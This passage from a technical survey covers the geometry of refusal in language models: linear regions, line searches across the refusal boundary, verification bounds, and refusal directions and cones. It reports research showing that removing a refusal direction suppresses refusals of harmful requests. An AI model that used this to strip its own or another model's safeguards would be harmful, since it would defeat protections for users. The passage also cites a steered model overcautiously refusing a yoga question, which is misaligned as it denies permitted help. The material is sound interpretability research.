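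Other methods start in one region and cross its faces to reach the neighbours. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) describes several algorithms that do this. In *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (2026), Gaines and Bi used linear programming to find which gates form each region's faces. They listed about 5 million regions for networks with five inputs and 64 gates. For 128 gates acting on a ten-dimensional hidden layer of an image classifier, they stopped after 8 million regions. Hanin and Rolnick's formula gives about $3 \times 10^{14}$ for a network of that size.

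Gaines and Bi also prove that in $d$ dimensions a region has at most $2d$ neighbours on average, for any width or depth. In 896 dimensions that is 1,792, so listing the neighbours of a single region might be feasible even though listing all the regions is not. The theorem covers fully connected ReLU networks, and they leave skip connections, which make up a transformer's residual stream, to future work. *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections* (2025) gives an exact algorithm for networks that have them, but finding every region with it requires going through every combination of neurons being on or off.

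The fastest recent results come from Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*. Their method treats each region of one layer as the parent of the regions that the next layer creates inside it, so separate processors can subdivide different parents without coordinating. It found 6.37 million regions in 940 seconds for a control network with eight inputs and two layers of 256 gates. Two competing tools failed to finish within an hour. On a network for avoiding aircraft collisions, with five inputs and 300 gates, the method took 8 seconds, compared with 350 and 1,212 for the other tools. The step that finds a region's faces becomes computationally demanding as the number of inputs grows, and Yarbrough and colleagues tested no network with more than ten.

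No one appears to have run an enumeration method on a full language model. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* comes closest, with experiments on Phi-2 and Gemma-2-2B, which have between two and three billion parameters. It labels the region around a hidden vector by making the vector's position attend only to itself in all later layers, then running the model. The label is the token that scores highest. This method labels one region at a time and does not find the region's faces. Switching off attention to the rest of the prompt also changes the function the model computes, so a boundary between these labels would differ from the refusal boundary defined earlier.

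### A line search between two activations

A line search is affordable on the original model, without a piecewise-linear copy. It uses the default score and space chosen earlier, with a matched pair of requests. Let $h_0$ be the answered request's activation and $h_1$ the refused request's. With the answered request $x$ as the context, define

$$g(t) = s_x\big((1 - t)h_0 + t h_1\big), \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

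The score $g(0)$ should be negative, and if $g(1)$ is positive, bisection can find a crossing. It evaluates the score at the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends have opposite signs, and repeats. Twenty halvings locate a crossing to within a millionth of the line's length.

Each evaluation runs only the later layers at one position, because the rest of the prompt stays the same and its keys and values can be stored. Twenty evaluations therefore need less computation than generating twenty tokens. Bisection finds only one crossing, so it helps to evaluate the score at perhaps 50 evenly spaced points first. This would still miss two crossings between the same pair of neighbouring points.

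The two-gate network from earlier has score $\text{ReLU}(x_1) + \text{ReLU}(x_2) - 1$. On the line from (0.2, −0.6) to (1, 1), the score rises from −0.8 to 1. The search tests $t = 0.5$, where the score is −0.2, then 0.75, where it is 0.4, then 0.625, where it is 0.1, and then 0.5625, where it is −0.05. The score is zero at $t = 0.583$, which is the point (0.67, 0.33).

Comparing the sign of every gate's input slightly before and slightly after the crossing shows which gates flip near it. For a SwiGLU unit, this is the sign of $w \cdot x$, the input to Swish. The list of flipped gates depends on how far apart the two points are. The last 12 layers of Qwen2-0.5B have 58,368 gates at the final position. If each flipped once and the flips were spread evenly along the line, about 580 would fall within any 1% of it. A long list of flips near the boundary therefore means little unless equally long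 stretches elsewhere on the line have fewer.

A list of only the gates that flip near the crossing can also omit the gate that matters most. In the example, no gate flips near the crossing at $t = 0.583$. The second gate came on earlier, at $t = 0.375$, and tripled the rate at which the score rises. Had it stayed off, the score would not have reached zero until $t = 1$. It therefore helps to compare the gates at the crossing with those at $h_0$ as well. To test how much one gate affects the position of the crossing, one can hold that gate's output at its starting value and repeat the bisection.

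The gradient of the score at the crossing is perpendicular to the boundary there and takes one backward pass to compute. The point and the gradient describe a small piece of the boundary. To see a larger piece, one can choose a third activation and evaluate the score on a grid across the plane through all three activations. A 100-by-100 grid needs 10,000 evaluations, but it shows the boundary without listing any regions.

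On a piecewise-linear copy, the line search can be exact. Qi and colleagues start with the whole line as one interval and go through the layers in order. Within an interval, each gate's input is an affine function of $t$, so they can solve for where it is zero and split the interval there. They then find every crossing by solving for a zero score on each final interval. If the copy uses zero-temperature attention, the intervals must also end wherever the selected key changes, since the score can jump there.

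### Bounding the distance to the boundary

The distance from $h_0$ to a crossing is only an upper limit on the distance from $h_0$ to the boundary, because the boundary may be closer in another direction. A lower limit requires showing that no point within some radius of $h_0$ has a score of zero. Neural-network verification tools are designed to prove such statements.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe the main approach, bound propagation. Suppose a ReLU's input $u$ can be anywhere between $a < 0$ and $b > 0$. Its output then lies between two straight lines:

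$$\lambda u \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(u) \;\le\; \frac{b}{b - a}(u - a), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

A method called CROWN replaces each such gate with these lines and combines the layers to get one linear function that is never above the score and another that is never below it. To check a ball of radius $r$ around a refused activation, one computes the lowest value of the lower function in the ball. If it is positive, the score is positive throughout the ball, and the boundary is at least $r$ away. For an answered activation, the boundary is at least $r$ away if the highest value of the upper function in the ball is negative.

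If the check fails, the boundary may still be further away than $r$, because the bounds can be loose. The simplest method tracks only a range for each number and ignores how the numbers depend on each other. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are between −1 and 1, then $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ each lie between −2 and 2. Adding those ranges gives −4 to 4, but the actual sum is $2x_1$, which lies between −2 and 2. CROWN avoids this error by keeping track of how each number depends on the inputs.

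A complete verifier settles uncertain cases by splitting them by whether a gate is on or off and computing new bounds for each part. The number of parts can grow exponentially, and the verification problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. GPU memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin reduced peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks by dividing the weights between two GPUs, without changing the bounds. But in complete verification, they found that the adjustable slopes $\lambda$ for each gate used more memory than the weights.

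In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the first end-to-end verification of a model with 124 million parameters, the transformer GPT-2 small. They let every number in the token embeddings vary slightly. By their calibration, changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3–7% of the change needed to reach the nearest different token.

On GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, the method certified 41.1% of cases and took about 2,700 seconds per sample. A search for counterexamples found none in 90.9% of cases, so the method probably failed to certify many stable ones. The multi-layer results also use an error term estimated from samples and enlarged by a safety factor. No counterexamples were found in 450 tests, but these multi-layer certificates are weaker than proofs because they depend on sampling.

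*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) substitutes a small symbolic program for a mechanism in GPT-2 that handles quotation marks. The verification covers 1,280 prompts and applies to the modified model, not to GPT-2 itself.

Both GPT-2 models are smaller than Qwen2-0.5B, which is tiny by current standards. But bounding a refusal score could be easier than verifying a whole model, because only one activation varies and only the later layers matter. In Qwen2-0.5B, that activation has 896 numbers, and 12 layers follow it. Verifying GPT-2 small on a 20-token prompt means tracking the effects of 15,360 embedding values through all 12 of its layers. Nobody appears to have tried to bound a refusal score this way. If a tool certified a radius of 0.1 and the nearest known crossing were 5 units away, the boundary's true distance could be anywhere between those two values.

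### Signs that a slice is misleading

Most points on a line between two activations don't come from any prompt. If two activations have equal length and are at right angles, their midpoint is 71% as long as either one. The later blocks then add their outputs to an unusually short vector, which can change how much those outputs affect the reply. Humayun and colleagues display boundary samples that are blends of the images that define the slice, and some blends between a 2 and a 3 clearly look like a 3.

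The regions also differ away from real data. Humayun and colleagues found smaller regions around real images than around random points, and Gaines and Bi found that regions containing training data tend to have more neighbours. A crossing is therefore suspect if it is much further from the nearest real activation than real activations are from each other. It is also suspect if the refusing and complying tokens both have very low probabilities there, because the margin then compares two tokens that the model is unlikely to produce. Generating a reply from each side of the crossing helps to check for this. More closely matched requests shorten the line, and intermediate rewordings can provide real activations along the way.

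Results can also change with the slice. Humayun and colleagues took 20 randomly oriented slices around each of five images in VGG11. The average region size varied between slices by less than a tenth as much as individual regions varied within a slice, and they suggest one slice may be enough. This comparison is weak evidence, because an average over many regions varies less than single regions do. It also concerns region size, not the position of the boundary. In one of their slices through a cat classifier, the boundary moved out of view during training, though the network still had to separate the two classes.

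A simple check for refusal is to search from one answered request towards many refused ones. If the crossing distances and flipped gates vary widely, one line can't represent the boundary around that request. Lines in random directions provide a baseline for how much the result depends on the choice of refused request.

Numerical ties occur when a gate's input or the refusal score is so close to zero that rounding decides its sign. SplineCam needs double precision for most of its operations, Gaines and Bi slightly relax their inequalities, and Kim treats values within a small tolerance as zero. Ties can also come from the network's structure. Yarbrough and colleagues report that one competing tool gives incorrect results when many hyperplanes meet at the origin.

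Language models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so the margin between two tokens with logits in that range can be exactly zero along a whole stretch of the line. After about eight halvings, many coordinates of the test point may also stop changing. Typical symptoms are a score that switches back and forth over tiny steps and a list of flipped gates that changes with the precision or batch size. Repeating the last steps in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic usually resolves such ties, and the list should omit any gate whose sign still depends on rounding.

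## Whether region edges track changes in meaning or refusal

A line search between an answered and a refused request produces a list of gates that flip near the refusal boundary. The list is useful only if the places where gates flip are related to the model's behavior. Training might put region edges where the meaning of an input changes, or leave them scattered, with most of them irrelevant to any particular reply. No one appears to have measured this for refusal, so the evidence comes from image classes, ordinary English text and toxic comments.

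### Three predictions about regions and meaning

Black and colleagues started from the problem that many neurons, the hidden units of a network, respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in GPT-2 Medium, an early language model, responds to commas in lists, to adjectives such as "small" and "lame", and to some prepositions. Directions in activation space often have a single meaning, but in a network with gates that meaning can depend on how far along the direction an activation lies. When the researchers scaled up a hidden layer's activations for a picture of a cougar, without changing their direction, the network's answer changed to cheetah.

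They propose regions as the solution. Two regions that share a face differ in one gate, so they usually apply similar affine maps. A concept would then correspond to a group of nearby regions that apply similar maps to their inputs. They derive three predictions from this idea and tested them on GPT-2 and InceptionV1, an image classifier.

The first prediction is that a direction with several meanings passes through several groups of regions, each with one meaning. To find such groups, Black and colleagues recorded GPT-2's activation patterns and clustered them by the number of gates that differed. A cluster in an early layer contained "http" and "https", and one in a later layer contained different terms for groups of patients in medical trials. The clusters were interpretable even though an activation pattern records only which gates are on, not how strongly.

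This is weaker evidence than it seems, because even random gates would preserve much of the information about which activations are close together. A random hyperplane through the origin separates two vectors at an angle of $\theta$ degrees with probability $\theta/180$. With thousands of random gates, the fraction that differ between two activations gives a good estimate of the angle between them. Clustering the raw activations also produced groups with a single meaning, such as strings of DNA. Comparing the trained gates with random ones would show how much the trained gates add.

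In the same experiments, Black and colleagues extracted 64 directions from one layer of GPT-2 small and found them largely consistent in meaning across the regions they passed through. If refusal has a direction like that, a region-by-region account may add little to a linear probe.

The second prediction is that edges are denser between different classes than within a class. For pairs of images, the researchers counted the gates that differed and divided that number by the distance between the two activations. They divided by distance because images of different classes are further apart, and so would have more edges between them anyway. The density was lower for pairs from the same class in the trained InceptionV1, but not in an untrained copy.

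Black and colleagues call the difference small but significant ($p \approx 4 \times 10^{-46}$). It grew towards the output, as they had expected, because early layers represent lines and curves, which can vary a lot between two pictures of dogs. But the density is averaged over the whole path between two activations, so it doesn't show whether the extra edges are where the classifier changes its answer.

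The third prediction is that if edges determine how far a direction keeps its meaning, the predicted class should change where edges are dense. Black and colleagues tested this by multiplying a hidden activation by a gradually changing factor. As they scaled the activation down, edge density peaked about halfway to the origin. The peak appeared even for directions made of random noise, but not in untrained networks. As they scaled the activation up, it crossed fewer and fewer edges, but the predicted class still changed, in places where edges were sparse. The researchers consider this prediction only partly supported.

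Region edges can fail to track changes in refusal because a score can reach zero in the middle of a region. Far from the origin the regions are large, so the answer has room to change without any gate flipping.

Scaling would also work differently in current language models. Balestriero and colleagues point out that the gates in these models have no offsets, so the regions of a single MLP block are cones from the origin. Multiplying the block's input by a positive number therefore keeps it in the same cone. Gates can still flip in later layers, because each block adds its output to the scaled vector, which changes the vector's direction.

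A single region is too small to be a unit of meaning, so any concept worth naming would have to span many regions. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) counts the activation patterns that 220,738 samples produced in a two-layer transformer with ReLU gates. The first layer had 67,313 different patterns, or about 3.3 samples per pattern, and the second had 145,834, or about 1.5. Most of the second layer's regions therefore hold only one or two samples.

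### One jump in the output, thousands of flips

Defining regions by the model's output instead of its gates gives larger regions. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, describe stable regions, which are parts of activation space where the model's output barely changes. At their borders, a small step changes the output a lot.

Their method resembles the line search described earlier. They blend the residual stream vectors $A$ and $B$ of two prompts after the first layer, at the last token, and measure how far the model's final vector moves:

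$$d(\alpha) = \|F(A) - F(A + \alpha(B - A))\|$$

$F$ stands for the remaining layers, with the first prompt as context, and $\alpha$ takes 50 evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. If the output changed at a steady rate, $d(\alpha)/d(1)$ would be a straight line.

The model's top prediction is "quiet" after the prompt "The house at the end of the street was very" and "a" when "in" is added to the end. In Qwen2-0.5B, this pair of prompts and two other dissimilar pairs gave curves that were flat at both ends with a sharp jump between them. The difference between the logits of the two predictions followed a similar curve, so the jump coincides with a change in the model's top prediction. Three pairs chosen for their similarity, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", gave nearly straight lines, which Janiak and colleagues interpret as a sign that both prompts lie in the same stable region.

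They repeated the test with 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books, using Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The typical curve was sharper in larger models. It was almost straight with random weights and sharpened during training. The sharpening levelled off earlier in OLMo-1B than in OLMo-7B. Pictures of planes through OLMo-7B's activation space show a smooth gradient before training, then solid areas whose borders sharpen as training continues. Some of those areas may have split in two. The curves alone can't show whether the sharpening comes from additional regions or from sharper borders between existing ones.

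Janiak and colleagues caution that they tested only a handful of relatively small models. They mention similar results for GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not for Gemma, and they don't explain the exception. Anyone using a method that relies on stable regions would therefore need to check that each model has them.

To compare stable regions with linear regions, they counted the gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B that had different signs at the two ends of a line. Hundreds or thousands of the layer's 4,864 gates did, although the output typically jumped only once along the line. The count is a lower limit on the number of edges crossed, because it leaves out the other layers and any gate that flips and flips back. A count this large is unsurprising, since two perpendicular activations would differ in about half the gates, or 2,432, if the hyperplanes had random orientations. The single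 jump is more informative, because it means the line crosses most of its edges without any abrupt change in the output.

### Why most edges don't matter to one behaviour

In a ReLU network, no edge can cause a jump by itself. The output is continuous, so crossing an edge changes only its slope. What looks like a jump is a short stretch where the slope is steep, with edges at both ends. Two gates are enough to produce one:

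$$k\,\text{ReLU}(t - t_0) - k\,\text{ReLU}(t - t_0 - 1/k)$$

This function is 0 up to $t_0$, climbs to 1 over a distance of $1/k$, and stays there. With $t_0 = 0.5$ and $k = 100$, the climb takes up 1% of a line of length one. Subtracting one half turns the function into a refusal score that crosses zero at $t = 0.505$, halfway between the region edges at $0.5$ and $0.51$. A thousand other gates could flip anywhere on the line without moving that crossing if the score doesn't depend on them.

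In a real model, the jump probably depends on many more gates, and attention can contribute too. Janiak and colleagues did not trace the jump to particular gates. Still, their result makes the number of flipped gates a poor measure of how close a request is to the refusal boundary. A request a thousand flips from the boundary might need a smaller change in its activation to reach it than a request only ten flips away.

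A burst of gate flips at the refusal boundary could occur even if training had not put edges there. Gates in the last layer respond to a residual stream that earlier layers have already changed. If the stream jumps at the boundary, the jump will flip many last-layer gates, wherever their hyperplanes are.

One way to correct for this is to divide the number of flips in a layer by the angle that layer's input turns. A gate without an offset depends only on the direction of its input. If the hyperplanes were randomly oriented, a 10-degree turn would flip about 270 of 4,864 gates. If equal turns flipped clearly more gates near the refusal boundary than elsewhere, that would be evidence of extra edges. Trained weights and real activations aren't randomly oriented, so lines between two answered requests would give a better baseline. Testing the same lines on the model from before refusal training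 would show whether that training added the edges.

There is also some doubt about whether the stable regions track meaning. When Janiak and colleagues sorted pairs of passages by how abruptly the output changed, the passages in the smoothest pairs consistently ended in the same token, and those in the most abrupt pairs ended in different ones. They count this as evidence for a link with meaning. But the passages in one smooth pair end with "And when the" and "how much I am in the", which have little in common except their last word. After only one layer, the vector at the last position may still mostly represent the last token. Two vectors for "the" would then be close together, and the output could change smoothly between them whatever the passages meant, because almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short distance.

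That matters for refusal because a chat template ends every request with the same token, so the comparison has to use a later layer. Janiak and colleagues tried the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B and found smoother curves that still jumped significantly in the middle. Their prompts were story sentences and book passages, and it remains unknown whether refused and answered requests lie in different stable regions.

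*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) rotates activations in an early layer towards a chosen direction and measures the resulting change at the second-to-last layer. Rotating activations, unlike blending them, keeps their length constant. Small rotations had little effect, but the model was more sensitive in some directions than in others. A stable region can therefore extend much further in one direction than in another, and the distance to its border along one line may be a bad guide to the distance along another.

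The other study, *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026), provides causal evidence. It suggests that a model's layers funnel activations into basins that lead to coherent text. It also found that steering, which means adding a vector to the activations to change a model's behaviour, moves activations from one basin to another. Adjusting the strength of the steering to carry activations across basins made the model more likely to write in the target language than using a fixed strength. The borders of these basins therefore matter for the choice of language, but they depend on how the layers transform activations and need not coincide with the edges of linear regions.

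### Region statistics and toxicity

Even if individual edges are irrelevant, statistics over many of them could still carry information. Balestriero and colleagues computed seven such statistics for each layer of a language model. For four of them, they averaged the signs of all the gates for each token, then took the mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation of these averages over the tokens. The other three are the minimum, mean and standard deviation of the distance from a token's vector to the nearest region edge. Llama2-7B has 32 layers, so a text of any length yields 224 numbers.

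A linear classifier trained on these numbers separated toxic from non-toxic text with an AUROC of 99.18 out of 100. The best of six off-the-shelf toxicity classifiers scored 82.08. A random forest (a vote among many decision trees) using only the statistics from the first three layers reached 94.68.

The comparison favours the region statistics because Balestriero and colleagues trained their classifier on examples from the same collection as the test set, while the other classifiers were ready-made. The collection may also have made the task easier. The researchers created many of the toxic examples by inserting a toxic sentence at a random position in each of 20,000 ordinary passages, and they used the unmodified passages as non-toxic examples. The insertion lengthens a passage and interrupts its subject. In a longer text, a per-token statistic also tends to have a lower minimum and a higher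 maximum, whatever the added sentence is about. Inserting harmless sentences into the non-toxic passages would have controlled for the added length and the interruption.

The natural baseline for testing whether regions improve on a single hyperplane is a linear probe on the same activations, but the comparison doesn't include one. Balestriero and colleagues also report a score of 99.88 on the Jigsaw challenge, a public competition to classify toxic Wikipedia comments, against 98.85 for the leading entry, which is again someone else's system and not a probe on Llama 2. Since the statistics are functions of the activations, they can't contain any information that the activations lack. They might make the information in the activations easier for a simple classifier to use, but showing that would require a comparison with the linear probe.

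Toxicity also differs from refusal. A model may refuse a politely worded request and readily summarise an offensive comment. The researchers included Mistral-7B as a control because its developer had not trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to teach models to refuse. Its score was 98.45, almost as high as Llama 2's. The statistics therefore seem to describe the text, and they would probably look much the same in a model with no meaningful refusal boundary.

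### Whether neurons can name the edges

Every region edge is part of one neuron's threshold, and the refusal boundary of a ReLU network can bend only where it crosses such an edge. If neurons had clear meanings, we could explain each bend. For example, a neuron for weapons might start to add to the refusal score there. The prospects for this looked poor in 2023, when an OpenAI project found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its loosest measure.

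That figure comes from Cammarata, who started the project and now takes a much more optimistic view. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activations and one for negative. Another 7% or so of poles have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how weak an activation can be and still count. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines.

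Cammarata also challenges part of the original case for regions. Black and colleagues suggested that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons (superposition), and that edges keep those concepts from interfering with each other. Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons in InceptionV1, the image model Black and colleagues used. After improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. If that is right, the edges in InceptionV1 may have had much less interference to suppress. The measured difference in edge density would still hold, but it would need another explanation.

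Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, examine both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The texts that activate it look unrelated, and an automated description based on them doesn't mention John.

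A bend in the refusal boundary depends on the gate's input direction and its downstream effect on the score. A description of what activates the neuron corresponds to the input direction, and a description of what the neuron adds helps to explain the downstream effect.

However, these descriptions fit best when a neuron is strongly active, while the edge lies where its gate is at zero. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at each step, which raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9% (*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay). Neurons had most of their influence when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy.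 The descriptions were more precise for stronger activations.

The neuron contributes nothing at the edge itself, and its description is least reliable there. The Titanic neuron's gate might open somewhere among texts about sea voyages, or among texts that have nothing to do with ships. A surface where a neuron's activation passes its 97th percentile would be easier to name, but it isn't the edge of a linear region, and in a SwiGLU model it would generally be curved.

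A neuron's two poles don't match the two sides of its gate either. A SwiGLU neuron multiplies its gate's output by a second factor, $z \cdot x$, which determines the sign of the result when the gate is open. Both poles can therefore occur on the same side of the gate's edge. The "John" neuron's gate, for example, is open only during its negative activations. A pole's label describes the combined effect of both factors, so it can't simply be used as a label for the gate being open.

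Then there is the number of neurons that would need names. In a reply to Cammarata, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active on each token to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them:

| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
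| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the number rose about twentyfold. inneratom-ai adds that the 92.2% figure leaves out a part of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B that is active on every token. With that part included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule, not 7.8%.

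These counts are for predicting text in general, and a single refusal score may depend on far fewer neurons. inneratom-ai credits the research group Transluce with showing that neuron circuits can be both small and faithful to the model. Facts, however, seem to involve many neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many of them to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented related concepts. If refusal works the same way, one gate would seldom explain a bend in the boundary, and the explanation would instead be a long list of small contributions, each of them readable.

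In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected readable neurons to detect harmful text without training a classifier. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but were usually less accurate than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

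## How refusal directions and cones relate to the regions

Most studies of refusal inside language models push activations in a chosen direction and record whether the reply changes, without examining individual gates. If moving activations along one vector changes how often a model refuses, and moving them equally far along random vectors doesn't, the first vector has a causal effect on refusal. These results constrain the shape of the refusal boundary, even though the studies don't compute any regions.

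### One direction in thirteen models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged a model's activations over 128 harmful instructions, did the same for 128 harmless ones, and took the difference:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

This vector points from the typical harmless activation to the typical harmful one. It differs by layer and by template position after the request, so they used 32 more prompts of each type to choose the version that affected refusal most cleanly.

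In tests on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, adding the vector to the activations made the models refuse harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. Removing the activations' component along the vector reduced refusals on 100 harmful instructions. Changing the activations along one dimension was therefore enough to move these models across the refusal boundary in either direction.

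Arditi and colleagues call the result an existence proof. The vector is the best of many candidates, so its success doesn't show that it is the only one that works. They also leave open whether the vector represents refusal itself or another concept, such as "harm" or "danger".

### The missing offset

Removing a component sets it to zero, which treats the origin of activation space as a neutral point. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, object that typical activations are often far from the origin, and that the typical level of a behaviour isn't "none". They measure from a reference point $h_0$ instead:

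$$\alpha(h) = \frac{r \cdot (h - h_0)}{\|r\|^2}$$

If $h_0$ is the average harmless activation, $\alpha$ is 0 at $h_0$ and 1 at the average harmful activation. The constant term makes $\alpha$ an affine function of $h$. A threshold on $\alpha$ defines a hyperplane perpendicular to $r$, so the claim that refusal is affine is close to the single-hyperplane alternative.

The offset mattered most in RWKV, a recurrent network rather than a transformer. The model wrote nonsense when Marshall and colleagues removed the component without an offset, but wrote coherent text when they used one.

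The main experiment by Marshall and colleagues, on ten models, comes close to testing whether the boundary is flat. They set $\alpha$ to the same value for harmful and harmless prompts, at every position of one layer, so that no information could bypass the change. If $\alpha$ alone determined refusal, the model would refuse both kinds of prompt equally often at any value of $\alpha$. In Llama 3 8B, the two refusal rates nearly matched when $\alpha$ was −0.5 or 1.5, but were further apart between 0 and 1, so some other part of the activation still affected the reply in that range. They suggest that the vector may be flawed or the removal incomplete. A bent boundary would also produce a gap, but so would a flat boundary that isn't perpendicular to $r$.

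### From a direction to a cone

Wollschläger and colleagues, whose definition of a refusal cone appeared earlier, searched for directions by gradient descent instead of averaging activations. They wanted adding more of a vector to steadily raise the probability of refusal, and removing it to change the replies to harmful requests but not to harmless ones. They then looked for sets of perpendicular vectors whose non-negative combinations all had these properties.

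Wollschläger and colleagues tested each cone by sampling 256 vectors from it. They report cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. The weakest sampled vectors became less effective with each added dimension, so five isn't a sharp limit. This decline was faster in the smaller Qwen2.5 models. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that a longer residual stream vector allows more perpendicular directions that affect refusal. The vector has 5,120 numbers in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 1,536 in the smallest. In Gemma 2 2B, performance dropped markedly beyond four dimensions.

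Perpendicular directions turned out not to be independent. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of two such directions, the activations in later layers also expressed the other one less. This can happen inside a single linear region, without any gate flipping. Let $M$ be the linear part of the map from an early layer to a later one, and let $v$ be a vector of length one. Removing $v$ from an early activation $h$ changes the later activation's component along another unit vector $r$ by

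$$-(r \cdot Mv)(v \cdot h)$$

Even if $r$ is perpendicular to $v$, it need not be perpendicular to $Mv$.

They therefore searched for directions where removing one left the expression of the others unchanged. They found several, and in Gemma 2 2B removing more of them together had a larger effect. They interpret this as evidence of several distinct mechanisms. But they optimised all the directions towards the same target replies, which they acknowledge may have kept the search from finding fully distinct ones.

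### Different reasons to refuse

Models also decline requests that aren't harmful, such as incomplete questions or tasks they can't do. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate difference-of-means direction for each of 11 categories, using 32 prompts that called for a refusal and 32 harmless ones per category. They studied versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

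In Gemma 2, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular. The safety categories were more similar to each other than to the rest. A cosine of 0.5 does not by itself show that two categories share a refusal component, because most of the categories used the same harmless prompts as their baseline. Even if two categories have nothing in common, their averages and the baseline average could be equally far apart. The three would then form an equilateral triangle, and the lines from the baseline to the two categories would meet at 60 degrees, which is a cosine of 0.5.

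Joad and colleagues then added each direction to the activations for 200 prompts. They had chosen the prompts so that the unmodified models refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. These are the percentages refused afterwards for four of the directions, with harmful prompts first:

| Source of the direction | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General safety | 100 / 100 | 99 / 100 | 94 / 97 |
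| Hate speech | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 97 / 100 |
| Treating the model as human | 100 / 97 | 88 / 85 | 96 / 100 |
| Incomplete requests | 92 / 94 | 65 / 70 | 50 / 47 |

They conclude that the directions act as one shared control for whether the model refuses. The incomplete-request direction is an exception in Qwen, where it left refusal rates roughly unchanged. In most other cases the models refused nearly everything, so the refusal rates couldn't differ much between directions. The directions did differ in the wording they produced. The direction from requests that treat the model as human made models stress that they aren't human, and the direction from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

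Removal gave a less uniform result. With the safety direction removed, models still refused about 30–50% of requests in the non-safety categories. A direction computed from all 11 categories had a broader effect than any single-category direction. Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, which approximate an activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. A small core of dictionary entries was active for many types of refusal, while others were specific to one or a few.

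Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tested whether one, two, three or five directions could control refusal in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1 8B. One direction was enough for safety refusals, and different extraction methods gave distinct directions that worked about equally well. Even five were too few when the models had been instructed to decline everything, including a question about nuclear fission. Removing those five directions had little effect in Llama and made Qwen incoherent.

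The contrast may partly reflect how Wang and colleagues obtained the directions. They took the safety directions from activations at the end of a prompt, but the general ones from activations at the end of a complete reply. By then the model had already refused or answered, so the activation may have little to do with the decision.

The number of useful directions may also depend on how developers train refusals. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that training on refusals with more varied opening phrases can raise the stable rank of a model's refusal geometry, a measure of how many directions it effectively uses. A single direction might therefore work well partly because many refusals begin with the same few words.

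### Predicting refusal and causing it

A direction can separate refused from answered requests without being an efficient way to change whether the model refuses. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* compares six ways to recover a refusal direction in Qwen3-1.7B. It studies refusals to answer factual questions, usually about recent events, and doesn't test whether these share a direction with safety refusals.

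The six directions fall into two families. The first contains several linear probes and the difference of means, all derived from the activations of refused and wrongly answered questions, and their cosines with each other are 0.33 to 0.59. The second contains an entry from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary and a vector optimised to make a refusing opener more likely, which have a cosine of 0.64. Cosines between the families are lower, at 0.09 to 0.27, but still above the 0.02 or so that random vectors would give.

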